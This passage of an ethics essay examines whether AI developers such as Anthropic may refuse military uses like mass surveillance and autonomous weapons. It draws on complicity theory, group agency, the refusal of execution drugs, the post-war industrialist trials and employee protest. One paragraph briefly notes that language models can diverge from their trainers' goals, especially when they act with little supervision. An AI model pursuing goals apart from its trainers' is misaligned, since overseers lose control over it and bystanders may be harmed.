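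Contract terms also affect complicity. If Anthropic had kept its ban on mass surveillance and the department had secretly broken it, the company would have contributed to the surveillance without agreeing to it. If the company had instead accepted "all lawful uses" after warning that the law permits mass surveillance, it would have knowingly allowed that use. A company therefore has a moral reason to want even a clause it cannot enforce. But the clause does not excuse a company that expects the customer to break it.

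Lepora and Goodin hold that someone who is complicit has a case to answer but is not necessarily guilty overall. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while saving more than 1,700 Jews (other accounts give about 1,200). Supplying a government that will misuse a model can likewise be defensible if it achieves enough good. The fourth step is therefore often the hardest to establish.

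### Errors and rights

Anthropic gave two grounds for its red lines, unreliability and rights, which support the first step in different ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that language models can diverge from their trainers' goals, and that this risk grows when they act with little supervision. The developer has special knowledge of this problem. The department can accept the risk for itself but not for the bus passengers whom the model mistakes for a rocket crew.

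Once models improve enough, reliability can become a reason to supply them. Suppose 2 per cent of the vehicles that a drone attacks are civilian, so that it would hit ten in 500 attacks. If human pilots in the same conditions would hit 15, the drone is the safer choice, and a company that still refused on grounds of reliability would leave the army with a method that kills more civilians.

The objection from rights is different because greater accuracy may not resolve it. An accurate profile of a peaceful protester may be worse than a careless one. But a developer has no special knowledge of people's rights. It can judge as any citizen can, and it may be mistaken. So Anthropic's argument about weapons rests on expertise that the department partly lacks, but that argument will eventually stop applying. Its argument about surveillance could last, but it gives the company no claim to know better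 than Congress.

Fourteen scholars who filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) support both of Anthropic's red lines, but go further than the company on weapons. Catholic just war teaching requires an attacker to judge whether the force is proportionate and whether it spares civilians. The scholars think a person must make these judgements in each case, because they require practical wisdom and not just pattern matching. They would therefore oppose lethal autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable.

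A commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target can reasonably judge beforehand whether an attack is proportionate when the battlefield is empty of civilians, but not when a school bus might arrive an hour later. That judgment also doesn't address the scholars' other worry, that such weapons obscure who is responsible for a death.

On surveillance, the scholars argue that private communication serves human relationships, and that a government violates people's dignity when it treats those relationships as a source of data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, because mass surveillance gives a remote authority power over people it doesn't know. They accept that privacy is not absolute. Someone who rejects their theology can still accept much of this reasoning. But the argument would need more detail to show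 when a search for foreign spies becomes mass surveillance.

### Whether a company can have a conscience

Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not accept the department's terms "in good conscience". Sceptics think only people can have a conscience. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that only people have responsibilities, and that an executive who sacrifices profit to a social cause is spending other people's money. That complaint is weaker against Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its public purpose against its investors' returns.

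The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit answered the deeper objection in *Group Agency* (2011). They argued that a group can form judgements that are not simply those of its members. Suppose a board of three will supply a model only if it is reliable and the use respects people's rights:

| | Is the model reliable enough? | Would the use respect rights? | Should the company supply it? |
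|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition for supplying the model has majority support, but two of the three directors vote against supplying it. The board must either supply the model against the majority's vote or contradict its own reasons. To stay consistent over time, a company needs a way of reaching judgements other than simply counting its directors' opinions.

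List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls what it does. Anthropic met these conditions in February. This does not imply that a company can feel guilt or deserves the legal protection given to conscientious objectors, but the complicity argument requires only that the company be responsible. Even if the sceptics are right that companies bear no responsibility, the people who run and work for Anthropic are still responsible for what they help to do.

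The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe this responsibility in practical terms. Under them, companies should respect human rights as well as comply with national law, and should check whether their products contribute to abuses. A company therefore cannot justify a sale just by showing that the use is legal. If national law requires a company to act against human rights, it should still honour those rights as far as it can, though the principles do not require it to break the law. The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can be fined for ignoring them.

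### Rivals, monopolies and unwelcome politics

Because OpenAI took the work, Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented any particular use. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on services for drug users, describes a similar case in which Red sells Pat a gun to murder Zed, and Pat commits the murder. According to the paper, the philosopher Gregory Mellema considers Red complicit even if Pat could easily have bought a gun from someone else.

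This example shows that Red is responsible, but not that his refusal would have saved Zed. A company that cares about results must also consider who would replace it, because refusing could make things worse if the replacement would accept fewer limits. That would be a good reason for Anthropic to stay if staying let it prevent abuses. But Anthropic could not monitor or stop the department's use of Claude, so once it gave up its red lines, it would have had little influence left to justify taking part.

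A company's refusal matters more when no rival can supply the government, but it may also do more harm. English common law made innkeepers and ferrymen serve travellers who could pay, partly because the travellers might have nowhere else to go. This comparison has some force because the department depended on Claude in February. But an innkeeper who must provide a bed need not help a guest plan a burglary, so even a sole supplier with a duty to serve could refuse some uses.

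Suppose the religious owners of an AI developer refused to let public hospitals use its model in abortion care. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would object, and some of Hegseth's supporters would start defending corporate conscience. Anyone who accepts only one of the refusals has to defend the moral judgement behind it, and cannot rely on a general right of companies to refuse.

A rule that treats both companies alike would let a developer refuse a use if it announces the limit before the customer comes to depend on the model, applies the limit to everyone, and does not leave people in urgent need without an alternative. The religious developer could then refuse a hospital that had another suitable model, but not one whose patients would go without care. Anthropic would meet most of these conditions. It had stated its limits in advance, and the department could still have used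 Claude within them during a handover, but the terms for commercial customers and the military differed.

### Drug makers and executions

American states once carried out most executions with drugs that companies made for hospitals. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. Hospira had planned to move production to Italy, but could not give the Italian authorities the guarantee they wanted that the drug would not be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital, and that July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, required buyers to promise not to pass it on to prisons. By 2016, when Pfizer announced similar controls, more than 20 companies had restricted sales.

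The states looked for other sources. Some had already bought thiopental from a wholesaler operating out of a London driving school. Others turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Several used the sedative midazolam. In Oklahoma in 2014, Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die after the execution team placed an IV line badly and gave him midazolam and two other drugs. In January 2024, Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas.

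Executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016, though juries and courts also contributed to the decline. They rose above 40 again in 2025. The refusals delayed some executions and made others more secretive and perhaps more painful, but did not end capital punishment. Defenders of the drug makers can answer that each state chose its new method and the companies were not responsible for it. This is a reasonable defence against blame, but a company that refuses in order to help prisoners should still care how its refusal affects the way they die.

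The states generally did not force drug makers to sell to them, and they generally kept buying the companies' other medicines. Sales to prisons were also tiny, so refusing cost the companies little. A frontier developer may give up far more by refusing, and its product is harder to replace than the drugs, since states could turn to local pharmacies for substitutes.

### Industrialists on trial

After the Second World War, Allied courts tried German businessmen who had supplied the Nazi state or used its forced labourers. These crimes were far worse than anything in the Anthropic dispute, but the courts considered how far a government's demand excuses the supplier.

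In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose company had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. The prosecution had to show that they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. Both were hanged. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no influence over the supply. The outcome fits Lepora and Goodin's account, in which responsibility also depends on what a person knew and how much they contributed.

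An American tribunal at Nuremberg considered coercion more directly in the 1947 trial of Friedrich Flick and five associates. It acquitted four of them of using forced labour because the state assigned the workers, set production quotas and threatened severe punishment for refusal. It convicted Flick and Bernhard Weiss, who had sought a larger production quota for railway wagons and had also sought prisoners of war to help build them. In the trial of managers from the chemical company IG Farben, the judges similarly refused to excuse those who had gone beyond the state's orders on their own initiative.

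The tribunal that tried the arms maker Alfried Krupp and his managers in 1948 found that by refusing to use forced labour they would mainly have risked losing their factory or their jobs, and held that this could not excuse them. By that reasoning, the loss of billions of dollars in revenue would not excuse a developer that knowingly helped a government commit a serious crime, though a real threat of imprisonment might reduce its executives' blame.

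### Refusal without force

No police or court enforces a moral limit, so it restrains a government only if enough people act on it. A frontier developer's employees are well placed to do so, because the company needs their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

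During the Anthropic dispute, Google and OpenAI employees urged their executives to "stand together" and keep refusing the department's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. OpenAI signed its contract anyway. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026) quotes the brief as calling the designation an "improper and arbitrary use of power". The brief gave Anthropic support from its competitors' experts, but signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, and it took no labour away from the government.

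The drug makers showed that companies have more effect if they refuse together, though they did so largely through separate decisions. Competitors who agree with each other to refuse a customer may break antitrust law, so a joint promise by AI developers would be legally risky. Companies can more safely support each other in court. Microsoft (2026) filed a proposed brief backing Anthropic's request for a restraining order, and TechNet and other trade associations also filed one in the California case. However, a company can oppose a rival's blacklisting and still sell the government a model on the terms the rival rejected.

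Voters can act on a moral objection even if every supplier gives in. In 2002 Americans learned that a Pentagon research office was developing Total Information Awareness, a system meant to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Conservatives and liberals both protested, and in 2003 Congress closed the office by cutting off its funding. It let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and the National Journal reported in 2006 that parts of the project had moved to the National Security Agency. Voters could object because the Pentagon had described the programme publicly, but they could not object to the National Security Agency's secret collection of phone records until Snowden disclosed it.
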